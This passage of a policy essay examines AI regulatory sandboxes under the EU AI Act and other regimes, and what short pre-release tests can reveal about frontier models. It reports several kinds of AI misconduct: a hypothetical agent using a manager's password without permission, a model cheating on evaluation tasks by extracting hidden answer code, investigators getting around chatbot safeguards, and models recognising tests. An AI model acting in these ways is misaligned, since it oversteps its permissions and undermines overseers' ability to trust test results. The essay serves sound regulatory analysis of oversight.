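The protection from fines has limits. An authority can still declare that a participant broke the law, as Ahern warns, and can still use its ordinary powers to order corrections. It is also uncertain whether the protection covers fines for breaching the separate duties on general-purpose models. Article 57 rules out fines "for infringements of this Regulation", which is broad enough to include them. But sandbox supervision applies to a system, so a developer would be unwise to assume that good conduct in a test of its chat product protects it from fines for failing to assess the underlying model.

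When the test ends, the authority writes an exit report describing the activities, the results and what the authority and the developer learned. On request, it also provides written proof of the activities that the developer carried out successfully. The developer can use both documents as evidence of compliance. The bodies that assess high-risk systems before sale and the authorities that police the market must take them "positively into account", with the aim of speeding up the assessment to a reasonable extent.

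This is weaker than a *presumption of conformity*, under which an authority must treat a system as compliant until someone shows otherwise. The Act gives that presumption to high-risk systems that follow harmonised standards, which are technical specifications written by the European standards bodies. Even if a company leaves the sandbox with a good report, an assessor could still find that its system falls short. Ahern reports that some scholars want a formal link between the exit report and a faster assessment, so that companies don't have to prove the same things twice. Luxembourg has looked for a compromise in which its sandbox would give an "assurance of compliance" and leave official certification to the assessors.

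The case for a full presumption is weak for frontier products. A time-limited test with selected users cannot establish that a product will be safe for everyone. Critics of financial sandboxes complain that they give overstated reassurance, and a presumption would make such reassurance legally binding. The case is stronger for limiting an assessor's right to repeat tests already done properly in the sandbox.

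Under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the public can see the exit report only if the developer and the authority both agree. Even the Commission needs the developer's consent to read a report from a national sandbox. This protects trade secrets, but only the people who ran a failed test may learn from it. National authorities must publish annual reports, or at least extracts from them, that cover incidents and lessons, so some of what they learn still becomes public.

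### Programmes that relax the rules

The EU's sandboxes change very little of the law that applies to participants. Ahern concludes that the AI Act continues to apply during a test, because otherwise participants would not need protection from fines under it. Consumer protection, product safety and data protection law apply too. A narrow exception lets certain public-interest projects reuse personal data, but she expects its conditions to be burdensome. Britain and Utah, by contrast, offer to change or waive the rules, and a bill in the US Senate would allow the same.

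In October 2025 the British government asked for views on an AI Growth Lab. Companies would test AI products under supervision while the government or a regulator temporarily modified particular rules that hindered them. The government suggested testing in healthcare, transport, professional services and robotics. It proposed to keep some protections from being modified, including fundamental rights and workers' rights, and to stop tests that broke their terms or created unacceptable risks. When the consultation closed in January 2026, the lab was still a proposal, and ministers would have needed new legislation before they could modify rules across the economy.

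Utah already has such a programme. Its 2024 law on AI lets a state office grant a company relief from regulation through a *regulatory mitigation agreement*. The agreement limits the number and type of users and requires safeguards. In return, it can reduce fines, give the company time to correct a violation before any penalty, and specify when users are entitled to compensation. It lasts up to 12 months and can be extended once by the same period. The first agreement, in late 2024, was with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health app for teenagers. In January 2026 the state announced a test with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system works alone.

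Utah law reserves prescribing to licensed professionals, so without an agreement like Doctronic's, nobody could test how well an AI system renews prescriptions for real patients. The doctors' checks limit the danger while the company and the state collect evidence. Utah can relax only its own law, so federal rules on medicines still apply.

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would do something similar for federal rules. A company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify a federal regulation for its AI product. The agency responsible for the regulation would review the request, and if the agency did not answer in time, the office could presume it had no objection. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed four times, for up to ten years in total. That is long for an experiment, and the Canadian crypto platforms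 show how easily a temporary waiver can become the permanent rule.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Some criticism has come from groups that usually favour light regulation. The National Taxpayers Union's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025) argues that the United States needs better-designed AI sandboxes and could learn from the EU, Britain, Singapore and other places that have proposed or required them.

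A waiver only helps a company that a rule is holding back. Doctronic needed one because prescribing is a licensed activity. A frontier developer needs no federal licence to release a general-purpose model in the United States. All three programmes would therefore attract companies that apply AI in medicine, transport or law. A frontier developer might join to launch a product in one of those fields, but it would have little reason to submit the model itself to a test.

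### Would a large developer volunteer?

In Europe, a large developer has good reasons to stay out of a sandbox. People who advise companies on the AI Act told Ahern that well-resourced firms may prefer to rely on their lawyers and the ordinary assessment procedure, because a sandbox would lengthen the process and repeat work. She calls this evidence anecdotal, but it is consistent with what the Act offers. Large companies gain the least from free guidance, and because taking part gives no presumption of conformity, they would still have to do the formal assessment of a high-risk system.

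A frontier AI company also has the most to lose from a test. It would show algorithms and trade secrets to officials who may be supervising its competitors. The officials must keep them confidential, but that may not reassure a company whose most valuable asset is knowing how it trained its model. The test could also reveal that the company is further from compliance than it had claimed. A national authority that suspends a test must inform the AI Office, so a suspension could damage the company's relations with the regulator that supervises its models, even though the programme is voluntary.

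The European Union also lets developers of high-risk systems run real-world tests outside a sandbox, with safeguards but without the close supervision, and the 2026 amendment extended this option to more kinds of product. Companies can instead pay private firms for a testing environment where the regulator can't see the results.

A frontier developer might still join to learn early what the AI Office will demand, to avoid data protection fines, or to improve its reputation. The AI Office's view should matter a great deal to a company that will deal with it for years, though the company can learn some of that view by asking for a meeting. A large developer would probably bring products that raise difficult legal questions but pose little danger. It would have less reason to bring the product that its own safety staff worry about, since that test would be the most likely to end in a suspension.

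Smaller firms have the most to gain, and access is free for them, but The Regulatory Review reports doubts about whether they have the legal expertise to apply and to cope with continuing supervision. If they do not, a sandbox could end up with few companies of any size, because large ones do not need it. Spain received 44 applications for 12 places, so this fear seems exaggerated, at least while the programme is new.

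### Liability and moral hazard

Participants remain liable for damage their tests cause to third parties. The Regulatory Review reports criticism that this may keep developers away, and Ahern thinks the lack of greater protection fails to balance the incentives. She points out that informed consent from the people in a test does not remove the risk of a lawsuit. She suggests requiring participants to carry insurance that would compensate third parties, and notes that a 2018 British law used insurance to deal with liability for self-driving cars.

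The deterrent effect is probably smaller than the critics suggest. If the developer released the product without a test, it would be liable for the same damage and would expose many more users to it. A sandbox adds legal risk mainly because it leaves records. If the developer logged a fault in week three and an injury followed in week six, a claimant's lawyer will want the logs as evidence that the developer knew. A cautious legal department might therefore advise against entry, even when the test would make an injury less likely.

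Moral hazard is also a strong reason to keep liability in place. It occurs when people take more risk because they would bear only part of the loss if things went wrong. AI developers are in this position. They know more about their models' weaknesses than customers or regulators do, and outsiders can't easily check how carefully they tested. When harm occurs, the blame may be divided among the developer, the company that built a product on the model and the business that used it. The model's workings are hard to inspect, so a victim may be unable to prove whose carelessness caused the damage. A developer that expects to pay for only a fraction of the harm has less reason to spend money on preventing it.

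The problem is worst for the largest harms, because no company can pay out more than it has. Suppose a two-month test would cost a developer $200 million in delayed sales and cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. The test is worth 0.05% of $1 trillion, or $500 million, to society, so the developer should run it. But if the developer could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected saving is only $50 million, and it loses money by testing. The developer's expected saving falls short of society's whenever the possible damage exceeds the company's assets. Insurance helps with ordinary accidents, but any insurer would struggle to price or cover a disaster on this scale.

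The EU's exchange is quite well designed for developers that accept it. They avoid fines only if they follow the plan and the guidance, which rewards care, and they remain liable for harm, which gives them a further reason to prevent it. Supervision also lets the regulator see some of what they know. The weakness is that entry is voluntary. Careful developers have little to fear from an inspection, but careless ones benefit from secrecy and can stay away. A cap on liability might bring them in, but victims would then bear more of the cost of an accident. Developers of more dangerous products are also likely to want more relief, which regulators should be less willing to grant.

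### Choosing the most lenient sandbox

Ahern also worries about *sandbox arbitrage*, in which developers choose the country with the most lenient sandbox. National authorities have considerable freedom in how they run their programmes, and they differ in money, expertise and attitude. A country that wants to attract AI companies could be more lenient, and regulators with less technical knowledge than the companies they supervise might be so unintentionally. She fears a repeat of EU data protection law, where differences between national authorities undermined the common rules. Marcelin also lists the search for less stringent sandboxes as a risk.

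The Act tries to deal with this by requiring the Commission to set common rules, so that participation has the same legal effect throughout the Union. But uniform effect alone could make arbitrage worse, because if exit reports from lenient and strict authorities count equally, a company has an incentive to choose a lenient one. The common rules work only if the authorities also apply similar standards during the test, so Ahern puts most of her hope in active coordination.

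Her two main criticisms are that the sandboxes may offer too little to attract companies and that companies will shop around for the best one. These criticisms partly weaken each other. If no sandbox can waive the rules or grant a presumption of conformity, companies have only a modest amount to gain from shopping around. They would gain more if the EU made participation more valuable, so any new benefit should come with stricter common standards.

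The 2026 amendment seems to have removed most of the opportunity for arbitrage within the EU for frontier developers' own products. The AI Office alone supervises ChatGPT and Gemini, so their developers cannot look for a more lenient authority in another member state. Arbitrage within the EU remains possible for the many companies that build products on another company's model, and for products that fall under the exceptions. A frontier developer could also test in Britain or the United States and then bring the finished product to Europe, and a voluntary sandbox cannot prevent this.

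### Making entry compulsory

The case for compulsory entry rests on these weaknesses. If the law required a supervised test before the release of any sufficiently capable model, or of a product built on one, a careless developer could not avoid supervision by choosing not to enter. The regulator would see every important product instead of a self-selected group, and could compare them. Every developer would face the same delay, so none would fall behind a rival that skipped the test. And the regulator would not need to offer waivers or liability caps to attract developers.

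A compulsory regime would have to cover models directly, which would be its biggest difference from the EU's present sandboxes. If the law applied only to finished products, a developer could release a model for others to build on and leave the testing to its customers. The law would also need a threshold, and companies would have a reason to stay just below it.

If testing were compulsory, the regulator would lose one of the sandbox's best features, the willingness of participants to talk openly. A company that has asked for help may reveal a problem early, while one that needs the regulator's consent to launch will send its lawyers to the meetings and disclose only what the law requires. The regulator could demand logs and direct access to the model instead, but it would need skilled staff to interpret them. Financial regulators found they had underestimated their need for such staff, and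 the AI Office would have to compete for them with the companies it supervises.

A voluntary programme can also turn applicants away when it is full, as Spain did with almost three quarters of them, but a compulsory one would have to make their products wait. If the regulator has too few staff, a 90-day test becomes a much longer delay, and political pressure to approve products quickly would follow. The delay would do the most harm to a new company with no other product earning money. Some developers might also release their models elsewhere first. That would leave Europeans without useful products and do little for their safety, since a dangerous model released abroad can still cause harm in Europe.

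These drawbacks are a good reason not to extend compulsory tests to AI products in general. A hiring tool or an app for patients can do serious harm, but usually to people who can be identified and compensated, and the firms that make these products have practical reasons to seek guidance. The case for compulsory tests looks stronger for the most capable models. Only a few companies develop them, so there would be few enough tests to staff properly. The possible damage exceeds what the companies could pay, so liability gives them too little reason to take care. The benefits of a voluntary sandbox also appeal least to these companies.

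An intermediate option would keep entry voluntary but offer frontier developers something they want in return, such as government contracts or a guaranteed date for a decision. This would be easier to pass into law and might bring in most of the leading companies. However, a company that expected to fail the test could give up the contract and release its model anyway.

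## The testing plan and the time limit

Whether a developer volunteers for a supervised test or has to take one, it must agree on a testing plan with the regulator. In an EU sandbox, the developer is protected from fines only as long as it follows the plan. If the plan is vague, the developer cannot be sure it is protected, and the regulator will struggle to show that the developer broke the terms.

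### What an EU plan contains

The European Commission adopted common rules for AI sandboxes on 10 November 2026, in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487. The first public version was the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), a draft that went out for comment in December 2025. It required every plan to specify at least:

- the applicant and the AI system
- an estimated timeline, with an end date
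- the objectives and the scope of the activities
- the legal requirements that the test will examine, under the AI Act and, where relevant, other EU law
- whether the system processes personal data, and whether the data protection authority needs to take part
- safeguards against risks and, where the risks call for it, a procedure for monitoring, managing and reporting serious incidents
- a plan for real-world testing, if there is any.

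The recitals of the final regulation, as Europalov reproduces them, describe the plan in the same terms as the draft's. The plan should set out the participant's objectives, the safeguards, and the support that the authorities and others will provide. The final articles may still differ from the draft's in some details.

Under the draft recitals, authorities were to take account of templates from the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states coordinate their work on the Act. Under the final version, they should apply the templates and adjust them only where strictly necessary for a project's specific needs. This should make plans from different countries easier to compare, which may discourage developers from looking for the most lenient authority. But most applicants will probably be small companies with a single high-risk product, and a template written for them may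 suit a frontier developer badly, so an authority testing a frontier product should expect to adjust it.

The final recitals also let authorities charge participants the actual cost of their services, unless the participants are small firms or public bodies. A plan for a large developer could therefore include more testing than the authority's own budget would allow.

The description of the system matters most for updated products. Article 57 leaves open whether they can enter the sandbox. The draft admitted a product already on sale if it was due for "substantial modification", and newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek press report on the final rules, describes a similar condition. A developer that puts a new model into an existing assistant could therefore probably enter, and the plan would need to identify exactly which version is being tested.

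Objectives also need to be specific, because under the draft the authority evaluates the project against them at the end. An objective such as "improve safety" is too vague for the authority to judge whether the project met it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), the EU's privacy watchdog, suggested that authorities should also consider a project's objectives and scope when they select participants. This seems sensible, since places are scarce and an authority should know what it hopes to learn from a project before accepting it.

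The draft's list leaves out some of the terms that matter most for a frontier model. It sets no limit on the number of users or on what the system may do, and no conditions that would automatically stop the test. It also does not cover what happens to users on the last day, although the FCA required an exit plan from every firm in its sandbox. In their December 2026 recommendation on sandboxes in general, the member states suggested that the conditions for taking part could include an exit strategy, according to The Brussels Times, but they meant a strategy for bringing the product to market. The list is only a minimum, so an authority can add the missing terms.

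### Testing with real people

The amended Article 57, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, requires the plan for a sandbox test with real users to incorporate the real-world testing plan described in Articles 60 and 60a. Those articles were written mainly for tests outside a sandbox, where no regulator follows the work closely and the law itself has to set the safeguards.

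Article 60 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers high-risk systems such as software for recruitment or credit scoring. The developer submits its plan to the market surveillance authority in the country where it wants to test. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules this out. The test may last only as long as its objectives require, and no longer than six months. The developer can extend the test by up to six months without the authority's agreement, but must notify the authority beforehand and explain the need.

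Participants must give informed consent after the developer has told them the purpose of the test, its expected length and their rights. The police may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then the test must not harm the people concerned. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and can ask the developer to delete their personal data. It must also be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

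The reversibility rule suits a system that gives advice. If a recruitment program wrongly rejects someone during a test, the employer can put that person back on the list. The rule is much harder to apply to an AI agent that acts on computers, because nobody can recall an email once the recipient has read it, and a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. Such an agent could satisfy a strict reading of the rule only by drafting its actions for a person to approve, or by taking only actions that can be undone. Consent is also harder to secure, because a company's employees may agree to work with the agent, but the supplier who receives its emails has not.

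The 2026 amendment added Article 60a. The new provisions on real-world testing have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*. The Commission proposed Article 60a for AI in products such as cars, trains and aircraft, which have their own approval laws. Under its proposal, the Commission and interested member states would set the terms of testing in a written agreement. According to the recitals of the sandbox rules, high-risk AI in these products can be tested in real-world conditions in a sandbox only to the extent that the product's own law has incorporated the AI Act's requirements. Article 60a will therefore matter to a frontier developer mainly if its model is used in a vehicle.

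Most of Article 60 still applies inside a sandbox. Under Article 76 of the Act, the authorities must check compliance with Article 60 as part of their supervision, but they may waive two of its conditions. One is the six-month limit, which makes sense because a supervised test can safely run longer than an unsupervised one. The other is the requirement to protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. It is hard to see why a supervised test should need less of that protection, although the authority must still agree on suitable safeguards with the developer.

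General-purpose assistants are rarely high-risk, so Article 60 usually does not stop a developer from testing one on real users without submitting a plan. An authority that wants to require consent and reversibility in a sandbox test of such an assistant should write both into the testing plan.

### What the time limit does

The draft set no maximum length for a sandbox test. The length was to be proportionate to the project, taking into account the authority's capacity, how many of the Act's requirements the test would cover, and the project's complexity.

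An end date limits the public's exposure to an unproven product only if use is also capped. If a thousand people each give an agent ten tasks a day, it will receive 900,000 tasks in 90 days. If it makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 tasks, the test will produce about 90 such mistakes, and everyone can plan for that number. Without a cap on users, the end date does little to limit that exposure, because a popular assistant can gain millions of users in weeks.

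The cap also works only for harms that build up over time. If an agent releases a computer worm on day 12, stopping the test on day 90 does not help much. The developer must also be able to end access, which it can do if the model runs on its own servers. Once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can keep a copy, so a time-limited test of an open model has to take place before publication.

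The end date also forces a decision. A regulator may find it easier to let a test continue than to approve a product that could cause an accident or refuse one that people like. Canada's waivers for crypto platforms dragged on in roughly this way. The draft EU rules weaken the pressure to decide by giving the authority up to two months after the test to deliver the exit report. They also allow three months for selecting participants, so a 90-day test could take eight months from application to report, not counting time to negotiate the plan. By then the developer may be preparing a successor. A better plan for frontier models would require the main findings before the end date and leave the wider lessons for the exit report.

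The third purpose of a time limit is to stop a test from becoming an unlicensed launch. A company that serves paying customers under test conditions, with no end date, is in business under lighter rules. The date is less effective if customers depend on the product, because ending the test then takes away something they use at work every day. A plan can reduce the pressure to extend the test by forbidding contracts that run past its end and by making sure users know when their access will end.

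### When the model changes during the test

Frontier developers change their products often, and a supervised test is supposed to lead to changes. But if a developer replaces the model on day 50 of a 90-day test, the results from the first 50 days are for the old model, and the new one may have the same faults or different ones.

Under the draft rules, the two sides could update the plan during the test if both agreed, so the authority could veto changes to the plan. The draft does not specify which changes to the product require a new plan. A new model presumably does, since the plan describes the system under test, but a new filter that blocks dangerous requests may not.

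The plan should sort changes made during the test in advance, by what they could do. The developer should be free to tighten a safeguard immediately, as long as it tells the regulator and repeats the tests that the change might affect. Even a safety repair needs some retesting, since training a model to refuse one kind of request can change how it handles others. New tools or permissions should need consent, because they increase the damage the product can do. A new model should go back to the first stage. Restarting the time limit after every change would be the simplest rule, but it would give a company that finds a weakness on day 70 a reason to leave it alone until the test was over. Allowing all changes would be worse, because the regulator might clear a product that it had hardly seen.

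### When the developer wants more time

Under the draft, the authority and the developer could extend a test if the extension was justified and both agreed to it at least 30 days before the planned end. A developer may have good reasons to ask, such as customers joining slowly or a repair using up three weeks of the test. It may also ask because the test has become profitable, which is not a good reason.

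The 30-day rule prevents last-minute extension requests, but it can leave too little time to confirm a repair in a short test. In a 90-day test, the deadline for requests falls on day 60. If a serious fault appears on day 75, the authority must either end the test with the repair unproven or suspend it. The draft did not specify whether suspended days count toward the time limit. A simple fix would be to exclude them, up to some maximum.

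Since both sides must agree, the developer can also refuse an extension that the authority wants. A developer that is confident in its product, or worried about what a longer test would find, may prefer to leave testing on the planned date.

The draft did not limit the number of extensions either. Utah allows only one, for no longer than the original period, and this seems right for frontier models too. An extension should not bring in new users, because the test has not yet produced the evidence to justify adding them.

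### When the regulator has not finished

The law needs a default for cases where the regulator is still examining the results when the end date arrives. Under "release unless stopped", the developer may then launch unless the regulator acts to prevent it. Under "no release until cleared", the developer waits for a decision, however long it takes.

If release is the default when the time limit expires, a delay by the regulator exposes the public to risks that nobody has finished checking. The developer loses nothing by handing over its records slowly, and may even gain. The regulator has a strong reason to finish on time, but it may do so by cutting the examination short, or it may order a stop merely to gain a few weeks.

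If the default is no release, delays cost the developer sales and deprive other people of the product's benefits. The regulator also has less reason to hurry, because people will know it made the decision if it clears a product that causes a disaster, but few people will notice if a useful product arrives three months late.

The better default depends mostly on how bad the worst outcome could be. Suppose the regulator needs four more weeks, each week of delay costs the developer and its customers $25 million, and the remaining checks have a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching a disastrous fault. The $100 million delay is then worthwhile only if the disaster would do more than $100 billion of damage. A model that could help someone start an epidemic could easily do that much, while an assistant that drafts letters plainly would not. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real probability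 to within a factor of ten, but a potential loss of trillions makes waiting worthwhile over a wide range of guesses.

The EU's sandbox has no explicit default, but in practice systems outside the high-risk category can be released unless the authority stops them. A developer can release such an assistant the day after the test, even if the authority is still reading the logs. High-risk systems first have to pass a separate conformity assessment, so their developers have to wait. The 30-day rule in Article 60 also treats silence as consent, but it only allows a limited test to begin, which is easier to defend than allowing a general release in the same way.

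A regulator can soften either default by holding the product at its current level of release. Existing test users keep their access, but nobody new joins. The regulator gets a fixed number of extra days and must publish its reasons for being late. If the developer caused the delay by withholding information, the days lost should not count against the regulator. This will not satisfy a developer that wants to launch or a regulator that fears a disaster, but it makes a short delay much less damaging for both.

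### An invented example: 90 days with a computer-using agent

In the following hypothetical plan, a developer has built an office assistant on a new frontier model. It can operate a computer as an employee would, by opening files, filling in forms, sending messages and running commands. The plan assumes a law that lets the regulator refuse clearance, which an EU authority cannot do through a sandbox.

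The test measures how often the agent exceeds its permissions and how quickly the developer can detect and stop it. The data protection authority takes part because the agent will read employees' email. The model stays on the developer's servers throughout.

| Days | Who has access | What the agent may do | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | Testers from the developer and the regulator | Act freely on isolated computers with made-up data | 50 |
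| 21–45 | 20 companies | Read real files and propose actions; an employee approves each one | 200 |
| 46–75 | 100 companies | Act alone where the action has an undo; an employee approves payments, deletions and outside messages | 2,000 |
| 76–90 | The same companies | The same, while the regulator repeats the earlier tests | 2,000 |

The regulator has to agree in writing before each increase in access, and the test continues at its current level until it does. Each user at a company may start ten tasks a day, so the companies can run at most 950,000 tasks in total. If the agent were released to a million people who each started ten tasks a day, it would reach that number in just over two hours.

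The developer must telephone the regulator within an hour if the agent enters an account without permission or interferes with its own logs. It must report any loss of money or data within 24 hours and minor faults once a week. The 2024 text of the AI Act sets a general deadline of 15 days for reporting serious incidents, which is a sixth of the length of this test. The developer must stop every session immediately, without waiting for an order, if the agent enters an account without permission or the logs fail for more than ten minutes. If the agent takes more than five harmful actions per 100,000 tasks, the developer must freeze new accounts until the regulator accepts a repair.

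Any new model goes back to the isolated computers for at least ten days. The two sides have until day 60 to agree on one extension of up to 30 days. If a halt occurs after day 60, up to 30 lost days do not count toward the time limit. Neither an extension nor a halt raises the limit of 950,000 tasks.

The regulator sends its preliminary findings ten days before the testing period ends. On the last day it can clear the product for general release, clear it with limits, or refuse. If it has not decided, the companies go back to approving each action for up to 30 more days. If it still has not decided after that, the developer may release the version that needs approval for each action, but it cannot release the version that acts alone until the regulator clears it. The plan sets a different default for each version according to how much damage that version could do.

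On day 52, a supplier's website rejects the login of the agent at one company. The agent finds a manager's password in a spreadsheet and uses that instead. It places the correct order and no money is lost, but it had no permission to use the manager's account. The developer stops all sessions, calls the regulator, and adds a filter to stop the agent reading stored passwords. After the filter passes the tests on the isolated computers, the companies regain access on day 59, at first with approval required for every action. On day 60, the developer asks for 15 more days. The regulator agrees to 10, which moves the end date to day 100.

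The filter works for the rest of the test, but according to the logs, employees approve most payments within three seconds. To find out whether they are checking the payments, the regulator arranges with several companies to plant some wrong ones, which their banks know not to carry out. Employees approve 31 of the 50 planted payments.

On day 100 the regulator clears the agent for general release, but only for actions that can be undone. The developer must switch off payments, deletions and outside messages until it can show that people catch the agent's mistakes. The clearance covers only the version being tested that day, so the developer's next model will need its own testing plan.

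## What a short test can show about a frontier model

In the invented example, the regulator learned enough in 100 days to clear an agent for some actions and rule out others. Tests of real frontier models in the weeks before release have been less clear. Some of the reasons are practical, such as too few attempts or tasks that have become too easy, and a regulator with more time and money could address them. Others come from how the models behave when tested.

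### What evaluators do

Evaluators looking for dangerous capabilities start with a threat, such as a cyberattack, and design *proxy tasks*, which are safer exercises that call for similar skills. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on evaluations and regulation, also mentions "human uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a harmful task. Both methods rely on the exercise resembling the real danger closely enough.

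The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two kinds of exercise to test whether models can carry out cyberattacks. In a "capture-the-flag" challenge, the model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to find hidden data. In a *cyber range*, it must attack a whole simulated network. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take people about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The research non-profit METR (2026) used software tasks to test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports results as a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

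Evaluators also try to draw out the model's best performance, a practice called *elicitation*. A model that fails with basic tools may succeed with better ones, or when it can use more *tokens*, the fragments of text that models process. Evaluators often ask the developer to switch off its filters, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

Tests of safeguards, by contrast, need the product exactly as customers will receive it. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that all four products' safeguards stopped some requests, but that investigators got around them in less than 12 hours per product and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack.

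Evaluators examine a model's behaviour by looking for cheating, deception and attempts to hide misconduct. The model's final answer often reveals little about these, so evaluators need the raw *chain of thought*, the working a model writes out before it answers. The developer's records of the model misbehaving during internal use are also useful, because a rare fault is more likely to appear in months of use than in a short test.

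### What access they get, and for how long

OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without safeguards. METR could read the raw chain of thought, and OpenAI answered a questionnaire about risk and told METR about some internal incidents. METR does not report how many days the testing lasted. AISI likewise describes its main test of Mythos Preview in attempts and tokens rather than days, with ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. This makes it hard to say how much more evaluators would find with another month.

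METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, and it accepts no payment for such work. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, so METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A regulator with its own legal right to the information could avoid this problem.

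Governments have no guaranteed access either. In September 2026 AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. By October AISI was testing other new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The American body, CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's. It has also stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), so outsiders can no longer judge its methods.

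### When a model cheats

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that spelled out the expected answer.

METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. Under that rule, it estimated the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted the same attempts as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. When it discarded them, several long tasks had no data left, and the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these estimates robust.

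Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would avoid them under METR's usual rule but need them under the other two, even though the test logs are the same. Each rule has some merit. A model that cheats has not done the task, but a model that finds and exploits bugs in its test environment has shown a skill that matters for cyberattacks. A regulator should therefore set the scoring rule in the testing plan, before anyone knows which rule favours the developer, and publish the alternative figures beside the official one.

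METR did conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. This is sensible, but the other scores came from OpenAI, and a regulator would want to check them. METR had an easier job in November 2025 with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and even the top of its range was under six hours, so it could call the model a low-risk incremental improvement.

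### Two versions of one model

In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished the range "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before. AISI then received a newer *checkpoint*, or saved version, of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this checkpoint finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had failed to finish. Anthropic gave the stronger version to its partners, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

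The gap between three successes and six could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least that large would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The result on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely.

Both explanations weaken a pass or fail verdict. If the improvement was real, a verdict on the April version was out of date within weeks, although the model's name had not changed. If it was luck, ten attempts are too few to tell a model that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 60%. A regulator can reduce the first problem by repeating the most important tests on the exact version the developer intends to release. Reducing the second requires more attempts, which can be expensive when each uses up to 100 million tokens.

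### Tasks that are too easy or too artificial

Some of AISI's tests are also too easy for Mythos Preview. AISI estimates time horizons using a set of shorter cyber tasks. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so these tasks cannot distinguish a model whose limit is 12 hours of expert work from one that could do a month's worth.

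Scores also depend on the token budget. AISI caps these shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do. On "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the 100-million-token limit. A low score may therefore reflect the evaluators' budget, and a criminal group or a hostile state might use a larger one.

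A short test can also overstate what a model can do. AISI's ranges had no defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. It concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), completing a task proves that a model can do it, so tests establish a lower bound on the model's capabilities. They don't establish an upper bound, because a failure may only mean that the evaluators used the wrong tools or stopped too soon. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty with harder and more realistic tasks, but it would struggle to build them during a 90-day test, so it would need permanent staff to work on them between tests.

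### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave better than usual if it recognises that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported that models can recognise evaluations. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness* and have since measured it in more models.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 89% of the time. The newest model did best in each of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google families.

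These scores probably overstate how often a model would notice a test without being asked. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, and treat the answers as an upper bound, provided the models answered honestly. The style of the transcripts also affected the scores, because the models judged conversations written by Claude to be more like real use. The study did not test whether the models would behave differently once they recognised an evaluation.

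Other experiments suggest that they sometimes would. Li and colleagues cite several in which researchers changed the internal signals linked to test awareness, which changed the models' safety-related behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open models it examined distinguish internally between evaluation and real use. A model can register a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought, so the absence of any mention gives little assurance that the model hasn't detected the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, treats detecting a test and acting on it as separate questions. It warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

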